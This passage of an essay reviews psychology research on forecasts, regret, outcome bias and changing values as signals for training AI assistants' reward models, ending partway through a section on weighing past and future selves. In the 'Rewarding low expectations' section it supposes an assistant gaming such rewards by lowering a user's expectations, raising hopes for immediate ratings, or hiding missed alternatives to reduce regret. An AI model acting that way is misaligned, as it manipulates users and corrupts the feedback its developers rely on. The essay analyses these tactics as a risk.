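Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling (2012) argued that the field had been measuring accuracy in too narrow a way. If you expect to feel worse than I do after failing a test, and you do feel worse, our forecasts are right relative to each other even if we both exaggerated. They reanalysed the raw data of 16 studies with 1,074 participants, using only studies in which, as TherapyToronto reports, the same person made the forecast and later reported the feeling. Forecasts looked better by this standard. "We're not as hopeless" as the literature suggests, they say in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*

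However, the average correlation between forecast and feeling was fairly weak, at 0.28. If both follow a bell curve, then when two people face the same event, the one who forecast more happiness will turn out happier about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This kind of accuracy also depends on whether forecasts rank people correctly, but a pairwise comparison requires each person to rank options correctly. Suppose Ruth forecasts a happiness of 4 in Bristol but would feel 2, and a colleague forecasts 5 but would feel 3. Their forecasts are perfectly accurate relative to each other. If they also correctly forecast their happiness in Leeds as 3 for Ruth and 4 for the colleague, both will move to Bristol, even though each would be one point happier in Leeds.

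Newer studies cover ordinary life rather than elections and break-ups. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck and colleagues had 209 people forecast their feelings for the coming week and for each next day, then rate how they felt nine times a day. Another 69 people kept a two-week diary in which they named an unpleasant event they expected each day and forecast how they would feel about it. The Decision Lab's *Why do we overestimate our emotional reactions to future events?* reports that people did fairly well, with smaller errors than other studies had found for major events. People's reactions to outcomes may therefore add little to their comparisons of options when they ask an assistant where to have lunch. Reactions should add more when someone asks whether to move, which people also do too rarely to learn from their mistakes.

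Most forecasting studies follow people through one event, so they can measure how far a forecast missed but not whether the person would have been happier with something else. Ruth, for example, can't report how she feels in both cities. The housing lottery comes closer to a direct test. It randomly assigned similar students to different buildings, so researchers could check whether the buildings that students ranked higher had happier residents. Steven Levitt later ran a comparable study using coin tosses for people who couldn't decide whether to make a major change.

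## What a reaction to an outcome measures

The housing lottery compared students' forecasts with the happiness they later reported, so its conclusions depend on what those reports measure. A reaction depends on more than how good the outcome is. Two tenants can move into identical flats, and one will be delighted because she expected damp while the other is miserable because she expected a balcony. Ruth's verdict on Bristol depends on her life there, what she expected, and what she thinks Leeds would have been like. A developer who trains a reward model on verdicts like hers needs to know how much each of these contributes.

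### Decision affect theory

Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Decision Affect Theory*, used simple gambles to measure how payoffs and surprise contribute to people's feelings about an outcome. In their first experiment, 67 people watched a pointer spin on a pie chart, learned how much they had won or lost, and rated their feelings from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated). People who won $56.70 gave an average rating of 36 when their chance of winning had been 94 per cent, and 46 when it had been 9 per cent. An unexpected win of $5.40 even pleased people more than an expected win of $9.70.

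The second experiment, with 47 people, used gambles in which both possible results were wins or losses. The table gives average ratings when the two results were equally likely.

| What the person got | Could have lost $32 instead | Could have won $32 instead |
|---|---|---|
| Won $8 | 26 | 0 |
| Lost $8 | 3 | −26 |

People who lost $8 but avoided a bigger loss felt slightly better than people who won $8 but missed a bigger win. Anyone who ranked the two outcomes by these ratings alone would wrongly place losing $8 above winning $8.

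Mellers (2000), in *Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences*, sets out the theory behind these results. Leaving aside the conversion to a rating scale, the feeling after outcome A is:

feeling = u(A) + d(u(A) − u(B)) × (1 − s(A))

Here u(A) is the utility of what the person got, u(B) is the utility of the other result the same gamble could have produced, and s(A) is how likely the person thought A was. The function d converts the gap between the two results into elation or disappointment. If the person was certain of A, then 1 − s(A) is zero and the comparison has no effect. If the person also finds out that the gamble they rejected would have paid C, the theory adds a second comparison for regret or rejoicing:

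r(u(A) − u(C)) × (1 − s(A)) × (1 − s(C))

Disappointment is stronger than elation. In the best fit to the second experiment, getting the better of two results carried a bonus of 29 and getting the worse carried a penalty of 41, on a scale where winning $32 is worth 32. The theory fitted the average ratings almost perfectly, though it had 20 adjustable parameters.

### Happiness from moment to moment

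People also carry feelings over from one event to the next. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, they asked how happy the person was at that moment. They fitted the answers with this equation:

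Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

The sums run over every choice j up to the present one, t. CR is the amount the person received when they took the certain option. EV is the expected value, or average payoff, of a gamble they took. RPE, the reward prediction error, is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. The weights w set how much each of these counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes older events count less. The average γ was 0.61, so a pound won five choices ago had about 8 per cent of the effect of a pound won just now.

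Both w₂ and w₃ were positive, but w₃ was larger. Suppose they are 1 and 2. A person who takes a 50:50 gamble between £1 and nothing expects 50p on average, and winning adds 0.5 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.5, to their happiness. A person who takes a 50:50 gamble between winning and losing £1 expects £0 on average, and winning adds 0 + 2 × 1, or 2. A higher expectation makes a person happier before the result, but it lowers their happiness by more once the result is known.

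The participants started with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51, yet they were no happier at the end. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern of weights in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. FORRT's replication database entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists a 2021 study that mostly confirmed the results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fits a version of the equation to four other data sets, and again prediction errors have more weight than expected values.

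Two further studies give more reason to doubt that momentary happiness measures value. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to the chance of getting it. People's happiness varied with their errors in predicting whether they would win, which were useful for learning, and not with the size of the prize. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) found that people were less happy on average when they and a partner received unequal amounts, even if they received more.

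A developer whose app asked Ruth every evening how happy she was would therefore learn a lot about whether that day had gone better than she expected, but much less about whether Bristol was better for her than Leeds. The games had small prizes, and a question about her life as a whole might give a steadier answer. Even so, the equation is a good reason not to treat a mood rating as a score for the decision that led to it.

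### Regret and disappointment

People feel disappointment when a result is worse than what the same choice could have brought, and regret when it is worse than what another choice would have brought. *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) separated the two by controlling what participants saw. Participants chose between two wheels, each of which could win or lose them 50 or 200 old French francs. In some rounds only the chosen wheel spun, so a person who lost 50 could see that the same wheel might have paid 200. In other rounds both wheels spun, and the person could also see that the rejected wheel had paid 200.

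Among 18 healthy participants, the second discovery hurt more than the first. They could be unhappy after winning 50 if the other wheel paid 200, and they felt roughly neutral after losing 50 if the other wheel lost 200. Five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, enjoyed winning, disliked losing and showed some signs of disappointment, but the rejected wheel's result did not affect their feelings. Their choices also showed no sign that they anticipated regret, and they lost an average of 110 over the game, while the healthy participants gained about 367. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes reacted normally. The groups are small, but the results suggest that regret is a separate reaction, not just a stronger form of disappointment.

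Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005), in *Regret and its avoidance*, scanned the brains of 15 healthy people playing a similar game. In half the rounds, the computer chose the gamble. People's hearts beat faster when they chose for themselves, and activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, differed between wins and losses only in those rounds. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex rose with the size of the regret, while disappointment was associated with activity in other regions. Participants avoided gambles that could disappoint them when they knew they would see only their own result. When they knew they would also see the other gamble's result, they avoided choices they might regret, and did so more as the game went on.

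Regret has an advantage over satisfaction for training a reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the gap between two options, and a person who expresses regret is reporting that gap after living with one of them. The participants who lost 50 while the other wheel lost 200 were not pleased with the money, but they could see that they had chosen well, which a developer who recorded only their losses would have missed.

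However, regret also depends on what people learn about the option they rejected, as in the postcode lottery. Ruth's regret might double if an old colleague mentioned a pay rise at the Leeds firm, even though her life in Bristol and her values hadn't changed.

### When expectations distort the score

Suppose a person's reaction is the value of what they got plus half of the surprise:

reaction = u + 0.5(u − e)

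Here u is the value obtained and e is the value expected. Someone who gets 6 after expecting 4 reports 6 + 1, or 7, while someone who gets 7 after expecting 10 reports 7 − 1.5, or 5.5. A reward model trained on these two reactions would learn to rank the outcome worth 6 above the outcome worth 7.

With many people, the problem can disappear. Suppose moving to Bristol is worth 2 to half the people who do it and 10 to the other half, and everyone expects 6. The unlucky half report 2 − 2, or 0, and the lucky half report 10 + 2, or 12. The average is 6, exactly what the move is worth on average. In general:

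average reaction = average u + 0.5 × (average u − average e)

The last term is zero whenever people's expectations are right on average. If their expectations are off by the same amount for every option, the error doesn't affect the ranking, and the same is true of forecasts.

The ranking can fail when people are too hopeful about one option. Suppose Bristol is really worth 7 on average but people expect 10, while Leeds is worth 6 and people expect 6. Bristol will score 5.5 and Leeds 6, however many reactions the developer collects. In a reward model trained on choices, the same hopes would raise Bristol's score, because people choose the option they expect more from. Their choices would correctly favour Bristol here, so the developer would do better to use choices than reactions. If Bristol were worth only 5, the choices would still favour it, but the reactions would correctly rank it below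 Leeds.

A developer could reduce this problem by asking Ruth, before she moves, how good she expects Bristol to be. If the weight on surprise is known to be 0.5, then u = (reaction + 0.5e) / 1.5, which recovers the 6 and the 7 from the example above. In practice the developer would have to estimate the weight, which may differ from person to person.

The averages are also wrong if bad surprises count for more than good ones, as Mellers and colleagues found they do. Suppose everyone expected 6 from the move, and people subtract the whole of a shortfall but still add only half of a pleasant surprise. The unlucky movers now report 2 − 4, or −2, and the lucky ones still report 12. The average falls to 5, although the move is worth 6, so the move would rank below an option that always delivers 5.5.

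Mellers derives the general result for a gamble with two outcomes. If a person thinks A has probability s, and is right, their average feeling is:

s × u(A) + (1 − s) × u(B) + s(1 − s) × [d(u(A) − u(B)) + d(u(B) − u(A))]

The first two terms are the gamble's expected utility. If elation and disappointment are equally strong, the two parts of the bracket cancel, leaving only expected utility. With the estimates of 29 and −41, the bracket is −12, so an even gamble loses a quarter of 12, or 3 points, because disappointment is stronger than elation. This correction is small for most of the gambles in the experiment, which may be why expected utility and expected feelings gave such similar predictions of people's choices. The average feelings predicted by the theory correlated 0.89 with people's choices, but only 0.26 after Mellers and colleagues controlled for expected utility. For simple gambles,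 reward models trained on choices would therefore mostly match those trained on average reactions.

People's reactions to outcomes would match their values less closely when they misjudge their chances. Mellers describes a spelling test in which people were overconfident. Their correct answers surprised and pleased them less than if they had judged their chances accurately, and their mistakes surprised and upset them more. A reward model trained on those feelings would undervalue anything that people overestimate their ability to do, such as learning a language.

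Whether the 3 points are an error depends on what the developer wants to measure. Disappointment is a real feeling, so a developer who cares only about experienced utility should count it. But someone who applies to a conservatoire knowing that most applicants are rejected may think the chance is worth the likely disappointment. A reward model that favoured safe options would serve that person badly.

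### Rewarding low expectations

A system trained on reactions can raise its score without improving anyone's life. The reaction equals 1.5u − 0.5e, so lowering a person's expectation, e, by 2 points raises the score by 1. For example, if Ruth has already signed a contract in Bristol, an assistant could tell her that the first year is usually lonely and most of the flats are damp, so that a fairly ordinary year would pleasantly surprise her.

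Rutledge and colleagues describe an airline using the same tactic. News of a one-hour delay should please passengers who have just heard that there was a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay. But they add that low expectations make people less happy while they wait. A developer who asked for a verdict only after the outcome would miss that unhappiness, so the assistant would not be penalised if Ruth spent the whole summer dreading the move.

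Immediate ratings instead reward raising people's hopes, as they did for the chatbot in the simulated shop. An assistant trained on both kinds of rating might do best by sounding encouraging during the conversation and gently lowering the person's expectations afterwards, which would be little better. Checking the assistant's predictions would make more sense. If most of the people it warned about loneliness in Bristol turned out not to be lonely there, the developer could penalise the assistant for the false warning, regardless of how those people reacted.

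People feel less regret when they never learn what they missed, or when they don't feel responsible for the choice. An assistant trained to minimise regret might therefore discourage Ruth from keeping in touch with her old firm, or persuade her that she never had much choice. There is no published case of an assistant learning either tactic, but both follow from what the gambling studies found.

### Surprise in conversations with chatbots

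A chatbot can also affect how people feel before they have acted on anything it wrote. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people talked with a chatbot about topics such as gratitude, guilt and depression, and 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics. People were happier after the conversations than after journaling for nine of the twelve topics, with the largest differences for the most negative ones. The conversations lasted about five minutes and the journal entries about one, so some of the difference may come from having longer to recover from a painful memory.

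To explain the effect, Heffner and colleagues adapted prediction errors to language. They had a language model rate the emotional tone of each message a person wrote, from 0 for very negative to 10 for very positive. The first prediction error was the tone of the first message minus 5, the neutral point. Later ones compared each message with the person's first. Someone whose first message scored 2 and whose last scored 6 would have a first error of −3 and a last error of +4. Both the first and last errors predicted happiness afterwards, and the first had more than twice the weight of the last. The errors in the middle had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

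The chatbot's messages tended to follow the person's tone while staying more positive, and on negative topics people's messages became more positive as the conversation went on. But the researchers didn't ask participants what tone they expected. They assumed that a person's first message set the expectation for the rest, so the results are weaker evidence about surprise than those of the gambling studies, where the odds were on the screen.

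These are immediate ratings, so training on them would reward a chatbot for lifting people's mood within five minutes. That may be what someone wants after a bad day, but not what Ruth needs when she is deciding whether to leave Leeds.

### Judging a decision by its result

Ruth's feelings about Bristol are distinct from her verdict on the advice, but people find it hard to separate the two. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician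 knew the same facts in both versions.

Across all the cases, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher than identical decisions that failed. That probably understates the bias, because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answers. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each read only one version. The gap was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, much larger than in the original. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed a gap of 0.64, so telling raters to ignore the outcome may not be enough.

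It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision partly by its outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that if you don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that they missed or ignored something. If Ruth's new firm lost its biggest client, the loss might lead her to look back at the assistant's advice and notice that it had a real fault, because it never mentioned how much the firm depended on that client, although this was in the published accounts.

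She might also wrongly conclude that the loss was obvious all along. This is hindsight bias, which Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) demonstrated by giving people descriptions of events and telling some of them the outcome. Baron and Hershey explain that people who knew the outcome were asked what probability others would have given it without that knowledge, and their answers were higher than the probabilities those others gave. Fischhoff found that people were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them, and so overestimated what they would have known without it.

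Hindsight bias can make a good decision look bad even to someone who judges purely by the odds. Suppose moving was worth 6 if the firm did well and −8 if it did badly, and the evidence at the time suggested a 30 per cent chance of trouble. The expected value of moving was 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8, or 1.8, so it was a good bet. If Ruth now believes that anyone could have seen a 50 per cent chance of trouble, she will calculate 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8, or −1, and conclude that the assistant advised her badly. A written record of the original odds would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't remove outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey's students showed even with the odds in front of them.

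### What averaging removes

A developer with thousands of verdicts doesn't need each one to be fair. Suppose raters ignored the odds completely and gave every successful operation 0.85 and every failed one −0.05. An operation that kills 8 per cent of patients would average 0.92 × 0.85 − 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.78. One that kills 30 per cent would average 0.58. The safer operation still gets the higher average, because better decisions produce good results more often. Outcome bias is a serious problem in a single verdict, but the average of many verdicts can still roughly measure how often a decision succeeds.

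This works only if the data include the failures. If the developer asked the patients themselves, only the survivors could reply, and both operations would score 0.85. Users who are seriously harmed after following an assistant's advice may likewise stop using it before anyone asks how things went.

It can take many cases to tell which option is better. Suppose moving is worth 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 because some people are luckier than others. If everyone expects 6, the formula that adds half the surprise raises the standard deviation of their reactions to 6. An average of 100 reactions would then typically be off by about 0.6, and an average of 2,500 by about 0.12. If staying in Leeds is worth 5.5 on average and reactions to it vary as much, 100 reactions to each option couldn't reliably show which is better, but 2,500 usually could.

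Averaging removes only the luck that differs from person to person. If everyone in the data moved in the year before a recession, all 2,500 reactions include the same bad luck. Averaging also doesn't remove mistaken expectations that people share, the extra weight of disappointment, or any differences between the people who chose to move and the people who stayed. An average can also hide disagreement between people, just as a score fitted to pooled comparisons can.

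### Regret and learning

Regret can reflect more than luck. In *Learning From ‘What Might Have Been’* (2025), Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg had 176 people pick fruit 60 times, each time choosing one of three trees, which gave ripe fruit 70, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. Participants had to learn which tree was best, and saw only the fruit they picked. One group had to rate their regret from 0 to 100 after each rotten fruit in the first 30 rounds, a second group did so in the last 30, and a third never did.

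People reported less regret after choosing a better tree, although every rating followed the same bad result. Estimated regret was about 14 points lower for the best tree than for the worst. So people partly distinguished an unlucky choice from a poor one, even without seeing what they had missed.

Asking people to rate their regret in the first half of the game led them to choose slightly worse trees over the whole game than people who were never asked. The expected yield of their choices was about 1.6 ripe fruits lower, compared with an expected yield of 42 for always picking the best tree. Asking for ratings in the second half made no clear difference, although Petrova and colleagues had predicted that it would help.

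One explanation is that people who get a rotten fruit imagine that the other trees would have given a ripe one, and then partly treat the imagined fruit as real evidence. A model that learned this way fitted people's choices better than one that learned only from fruit it had picked. A model in which people imagined good or bad fruit based on their existing beliefs about each tree also fitted better, and the data didn't distinguish between the two explanations. In both models, a person who has tried each tree only once or twice has little basis for imagining anything.

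Ruth would be in a similar position in her second week in Bristol. If the assistant asked her then whether she regretted moving, she would compare a few bad evenings with an imagined life in Leeds, and being asked might encourage her to give up before she had met anyone. By month six she would know much more about Bristol but remember Leeds less reliably.

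## How verdicts change with time, memory and new values

Ruth could sincerely give different verdicts on Bristol in week two, month six and year ten. By year ten her memories will have changed, and she may want different things from life. A developer who trains a reward model on her reactions has to decide which verdict to use.

### The worst moment and the last one

When people look back on an unpleasant episode, they tend to judge it by its worst moment and its end, and to neglect how long it lasted. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. In its simplest form:

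remembered pain = (pain at the worst moment + pain at the end) / 2

Suppose a procedure lasts three minutes, with pain of 2, then 5, then 8 out of 10. The pain totals 15, and the patient remembers it as an 8. If the procedure continues for two more minutes, with pain of 4 and then 1, the total rises to 20, but the patient remembers the pain as a 4.5.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When they could choose which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one.

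*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the idea on 682 patients, who were randomly assigned to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients didn't know which version they were having, and rated their pain every minute. In the final three minutes, pain averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the added interval and 2.5 without it. Afterwards, patients who had the added interval rated the total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others.

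This is good evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory, but weaker evidence that people remember a procedure with more total pain as less painful. The extended procedures were only about a minute longer on average, which could be due to chance, and the average pain during them was slightly lower. Patients' ratings afterwards also correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33). The ratings hardly correlated with the length of the procedure (0.10), so neglect of duration is the clearer result. The ending may matter less in other settings. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, a randomised trial with an exercise test, the worst breathlessness predicted what people remembered, and adding the final breathlessness didn't improve the prediction.

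A developer could ask Ruth for a rating every week and average them, or ask her once, at six months, how it has gone. Her single answer will probably depend heavily on the month the firm lost its biggest client and on how last week went. There is a good case for using the running ratings for a colonoscopy, since few patients care what order the pain comes in. But if Ruth's father died at home with her beside him, she could reasonably give that week more weight than any other in the year she spent with him, while an average would count it as one bad week in fifty-two.

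### Things done and things left undone

The choices that people regret also change with time. In 1994 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec proposed that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) describes one of the original studies, which took place at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York. Of 32 people, 53 per cent regretted an action more than an inaction when they thought about the past week. When they thought about their whole lives, 84 per cent regretted an inaction more.

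Gilovich and Medvec offered several explanations. People can often repair a bad action, as Ruth could by moving back. They can't repair a missed chance in the same way, and they tend to imagine it would have gone wonderfully. The worries that held them back also come to seem less serious. If Ruth had stayed in Leeds because her sister was ill, and the sister recovered, Ruth might remember the job ten years later much more vividly than her fear for her sister. Her later verdict would then rest on less information than her original choice did.

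The pattern is real but probably weaker than it first looked. Richardson and Gilovich used a museum exhibit in Chicago where 2,600 visitors wrote down their biggest regrets, either from the last few days or from their whole lives. Actions bothered 58 per cent of the recent group more than inactions did, compared with 51 per cent of the lifetime group. The researchers suspect that many visitors were too young to have old regrets. Yeung (2021), in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated four of the 1994 studies with 988 people online. Three showed the pattern more weakly than before, and the fourth, from the bus stops, didn't show it.

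Kahneman thought old regrets about inaction were mostly wistful and doubted that they hurt very much. The two sides tested this together in *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998). They report that regretted actions mainly provoked "hot" emotions such as anger, while regretted inactions brought both wistfulness and misery, so each side was partly right. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* (Towers, Williams and colleagues, 2016) asked 500 New Zealanders about the greatest regret of their lives. These regrets were about 22 years old on average. Slightly more than half of the people described something they had failed to do, but those who regretted an action felt it a little more intensely. The gap in intensity also didn't change with time in the way the theory predicts.

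A developer who counted regrets could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who measured how strong they were. The timing of the survey matters too. One month after the decision, people who moved might report more regret than people who stayed, simply because they had done something, but after twenty years the people who stayed might report more.

### Regret about saving too little

Luck still affects a verdict after a longer wait. *Saving Regret* (Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 1,590 Americans aged 60 to 79 and asked what they would do if they could redo their spending and saving since the age of about 45. When asked only about saving, 66.6 per cent said they would save more. When also reminded that saving more means spending less, 60.9 per cent did. The researchers then asked what people would have cut, and let them change their answer if they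 couldn't have cut anything. Across both versions, 58.5 per cent still wished they had saved more, and under 2 per cent wished they had saved less.

Regret about saving seems to reflect bad luck more than weak will. Measures of personality, including several of procrastination, explained only 1.6 per cent of the variation in regret, while luck explained much more. Among people who had suffered a financial setback such as unemployment or illness and had no good luck to offset it, 73 per cent regretted their saving, compared with 36 per cent of those who had only good luck. In a comparison with Singapore, also called *Saving Regret*, Börsch-Supan, Hurd and Rohwedder found this regret more common in the United States, where more people had experienced such setbacks.

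Some of this is outcome bias, and some may be learning, because people who have been through a divorce or a long illness know better what savings are for. The survey can't separate the bias from the learning.

Information given just before the question also changes the answer. Hurwitz and Mitchell (2022), in *Financial Regret at Older Ages and Longevity Awareness*, surveyed 1,612 Americans over 50 and told a randomly chosen group how likely people of their age and sex were to live to an advanced age. The information raised the share who regretted not buying an income for life by about 11 percentage points, compared with 26 per cent who regretted it across the whole sample. A developer could use such information to make verdicts better informed, or could select facts that push verdicts in a chosen direction.

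Regret about saving too little also comes from the person who would have benefited. A seventy-year-old who wishes she had skipped her holidays at 45 would enjoy the extra money now, but her younger self would have had to give up the holidays and might have had good reasons for taking them.

### Patients and the public

Health economists have a similar disagreement over how bad it is to be ill. To value a condition, they often ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with it. Someone who answers six gives the condition a value of 0.6. The public usually gives a condition a lower value than people who have it do.

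Suppose the public values life with a certain condition at 0.6 and patients value it at 0.8. The table gives the benefit of two treatments, measured in years of full health.

| Treatment | Using the public's value | Using patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten extra years of life with the condition | 6 | 8 |
| A cure that lasts for ten years | 4 | 2 |

Using patients' values makes keeping patients alive look more worthwhile and curing them look less worthwhile, so neither set of values is better for patients in every case.

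One explanation for the gap is that patients know more about what living with kidney dialysis is like. Healthy people who imagine it make the usual forecasting errors. They think about the needles and machines but not ordinary evenings in front of the television, and they underestimate how much they would adapt.

The other explanation is that patients have lowered their standards. A patient who rates her life 8 out of 10 may mean that it is good for someone as ill as she is. Asking about years of life avoids some of that ambiguity, but she may also have stopped wanting the things she can no longer do. Both explanations can be true of the same patient. She may have found that her evenings are pleasant and also stopped wanting to take long walks.

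Experience alone can't explain the gap. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues reported that former colostomy patients valued life with a colostomy less than current patients did, although both groups had lived with one. Either the former patients remembered it as worse than it was, or their adaptation to it wore off after they recovered. Current patients also commonly say they would give up some of their remaining life to be fully healthy. A reward model trained only on their daily mood could miss how much they would value a cure.

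### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has fitted it to what is available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training yourself to want what you can have, because the fox doesn't notice the change. He also suggests a way to tell adaptation from learning. If someone prefers the country while living there and the city after moving back, their preference has only adapted to where they live. If they have lived in both and still prefer the same one after moving, they have probably learned something. By that standard, the colostomy patients seem to have adapted.

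Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) applies the idea to poverty. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water but didn't think of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme gave them something to compare their lives with. A survey before the programme would have found little regret. Nussbaum concludes that governments need a standard that doesn't depend on satisfaction, and proposes a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as live in good health and have some control over their surroundings.

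But adjusting to circumstances is often healthy. Nussbaum accepts that adults are usually better off for having dropped childhood ambitions they could never have achieved. The label can also become an excuse to ignore people. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised those who dismiss deaf people's preference for their own lives as sour grapes. To discount low regret, a developer would need other evidence, such as people changing their minds after learning about an alternative. If people have never had an alternative, their lack of regret is weak evidence that they have been well served.

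### "I'll be glad I did it"

Later verdicts can mislead even when nobody has made a mistake or lowered their standards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a way of thinking that most people use. Someone deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, so she works. By "glad" Harman means that she will prefer what she did to the alternative, whatever her mood. The full argument has four steps:

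1. If I do this, I will later prefer to have done it, and that preference will be reasonable.
2. I won't know less then, or be a worse judge of what matters, than I am now.
3. If I can reasonably expect both of these things, I should already have that preference.
4. So I should prefer to do it now, and I should do it.

Harman rejects the third step, which she calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose a fourteen-year-old is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, even if she sees that waiting would have made her life much better. Her later preference will be reasonable, but she should still wait.

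What it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love. The mother loves a particular child, who wouldn't exist if she had waited. At fourteen she doesn't love that child yet, so she doesn't have her future self's reason to prefer not waiting. Beliefs may be different, because they always aim at the truth, which doesn't depend on whom you love. So it can make sense to adopt a belief now because a better-informed future self will hold it.

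Harman's other main example is more disputed. Parents who don't give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would let the child hear, will probably love the deaf adult their child becomes and be glad of their choice. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because deafness closes off more than it offers. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doesn't accept that deafness is worse, and objects instead that parents who rely on this prediction consider only the future that follows from one choice. Howard retells a story about an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs, because it made him walk comically. A father can't justify that by predicting his son's gratitude, because the son would presumably also be grateful if his legs had been left unbroken.

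Comparing futures is an improvement, but it doesn't settle Harman's case. The fourteen-year-old would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties, so she would endorse whichever choice she made. She can't go by how strongly she would feel, either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can only just afford them. If Mary has a fifth, she will love the child fiercely and find the thought of life without it unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was careful. Going by the stronger feeling, Mary would have the fifth child, even though that would leave everyone else in the family worse off.

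Harman still thinks gladness is usually good evidence. It becomes weak evidence when it comes from misleading information, from love for someone the choice brought into your life, or from being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have been. A customer's gladness that she bought a kettle is unlikely to have any of these problems. Ruth's gladness about Bristol might have the last two if she met her husband there.

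Regret may be more informative in such cases. Harman leaves open whether some experience could make it reasonable to regret a choice that was best in every way. But people usually grow attached to the life they have, so if Ruth has a husband and friends in Bristol and still wishes she had never gone, a developer should take her regret seriously.

### Choosing an experience you can't imagine

Harman's teenager can at least predict that she will love her child. Paul (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, argues that before a dramatically new experience people can know very little about what their lives will be like for them afterwards. Paul's (2019) *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* opens with Dracula offering you a single chance to become a vampire. You have toured the castles and talked with his charming followers, and they all think you should accept. The argument goes roughly as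 follows:

1. To choose rationally in the standard way, you give each outcome a value and weigh it by its probability.
2. When you care about what an outcome will be like for you, you find its value by imagining it.
3. You can't imagine some experiences properly until you have had them.
4. Some of those experiences also change what you value, so it isn't clear whether your present or your future values should count.
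5. You therefore can't make these choices rationally in the standard way.

Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. A couple could decide to have a child because they want to find out what being parents is like, without pretending to know they will enjoy it.

Critics object to the second step, arguing that you can estimate how good an experience will be from other people's reports, as you might when choosing a restaurant that serves food you have never tasted. If nine in ten people like you are glad they had children, that is evidence that you would be too. Paul replies that settling such a personal question by statistics would, strangely, leave your own perspective out of the decision. The vampires' advice is also harder to trust, because becoming vampires may have given them the values that lead them to recommend it.

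A reward model trained on outcome reactions would be a large collection of reports like these. It could help with the third step, because thousands of people know what it is like to nurse a dying parent, which Ruth doesn't. It wouldn't help much with the fourth. Most people's values also change more gradually than a vampire's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* points out that love can transform someone little by little, even though having coffee with a new acquaintance isn't transformative. So a developer can't assume that surveying people before and after one big event will catch the change.

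### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a way to choose when values change. Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves a little like members of a committee. The value of an outcome is a weighted average of how good each of them considers it:

value = w(past) × u(past) + w(present) × u(present) + w(future) × u(future)

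The weights add up to 1, and the future self is the one who would exist if that outcome happened. When the outcome is uncertain, the person maximises expected utility as usual.

Suppose Ruth's past and present selves care a lot about staying near her sister, but a few years in Bristol would make her more ambitious. The scores out of ten might look like this.

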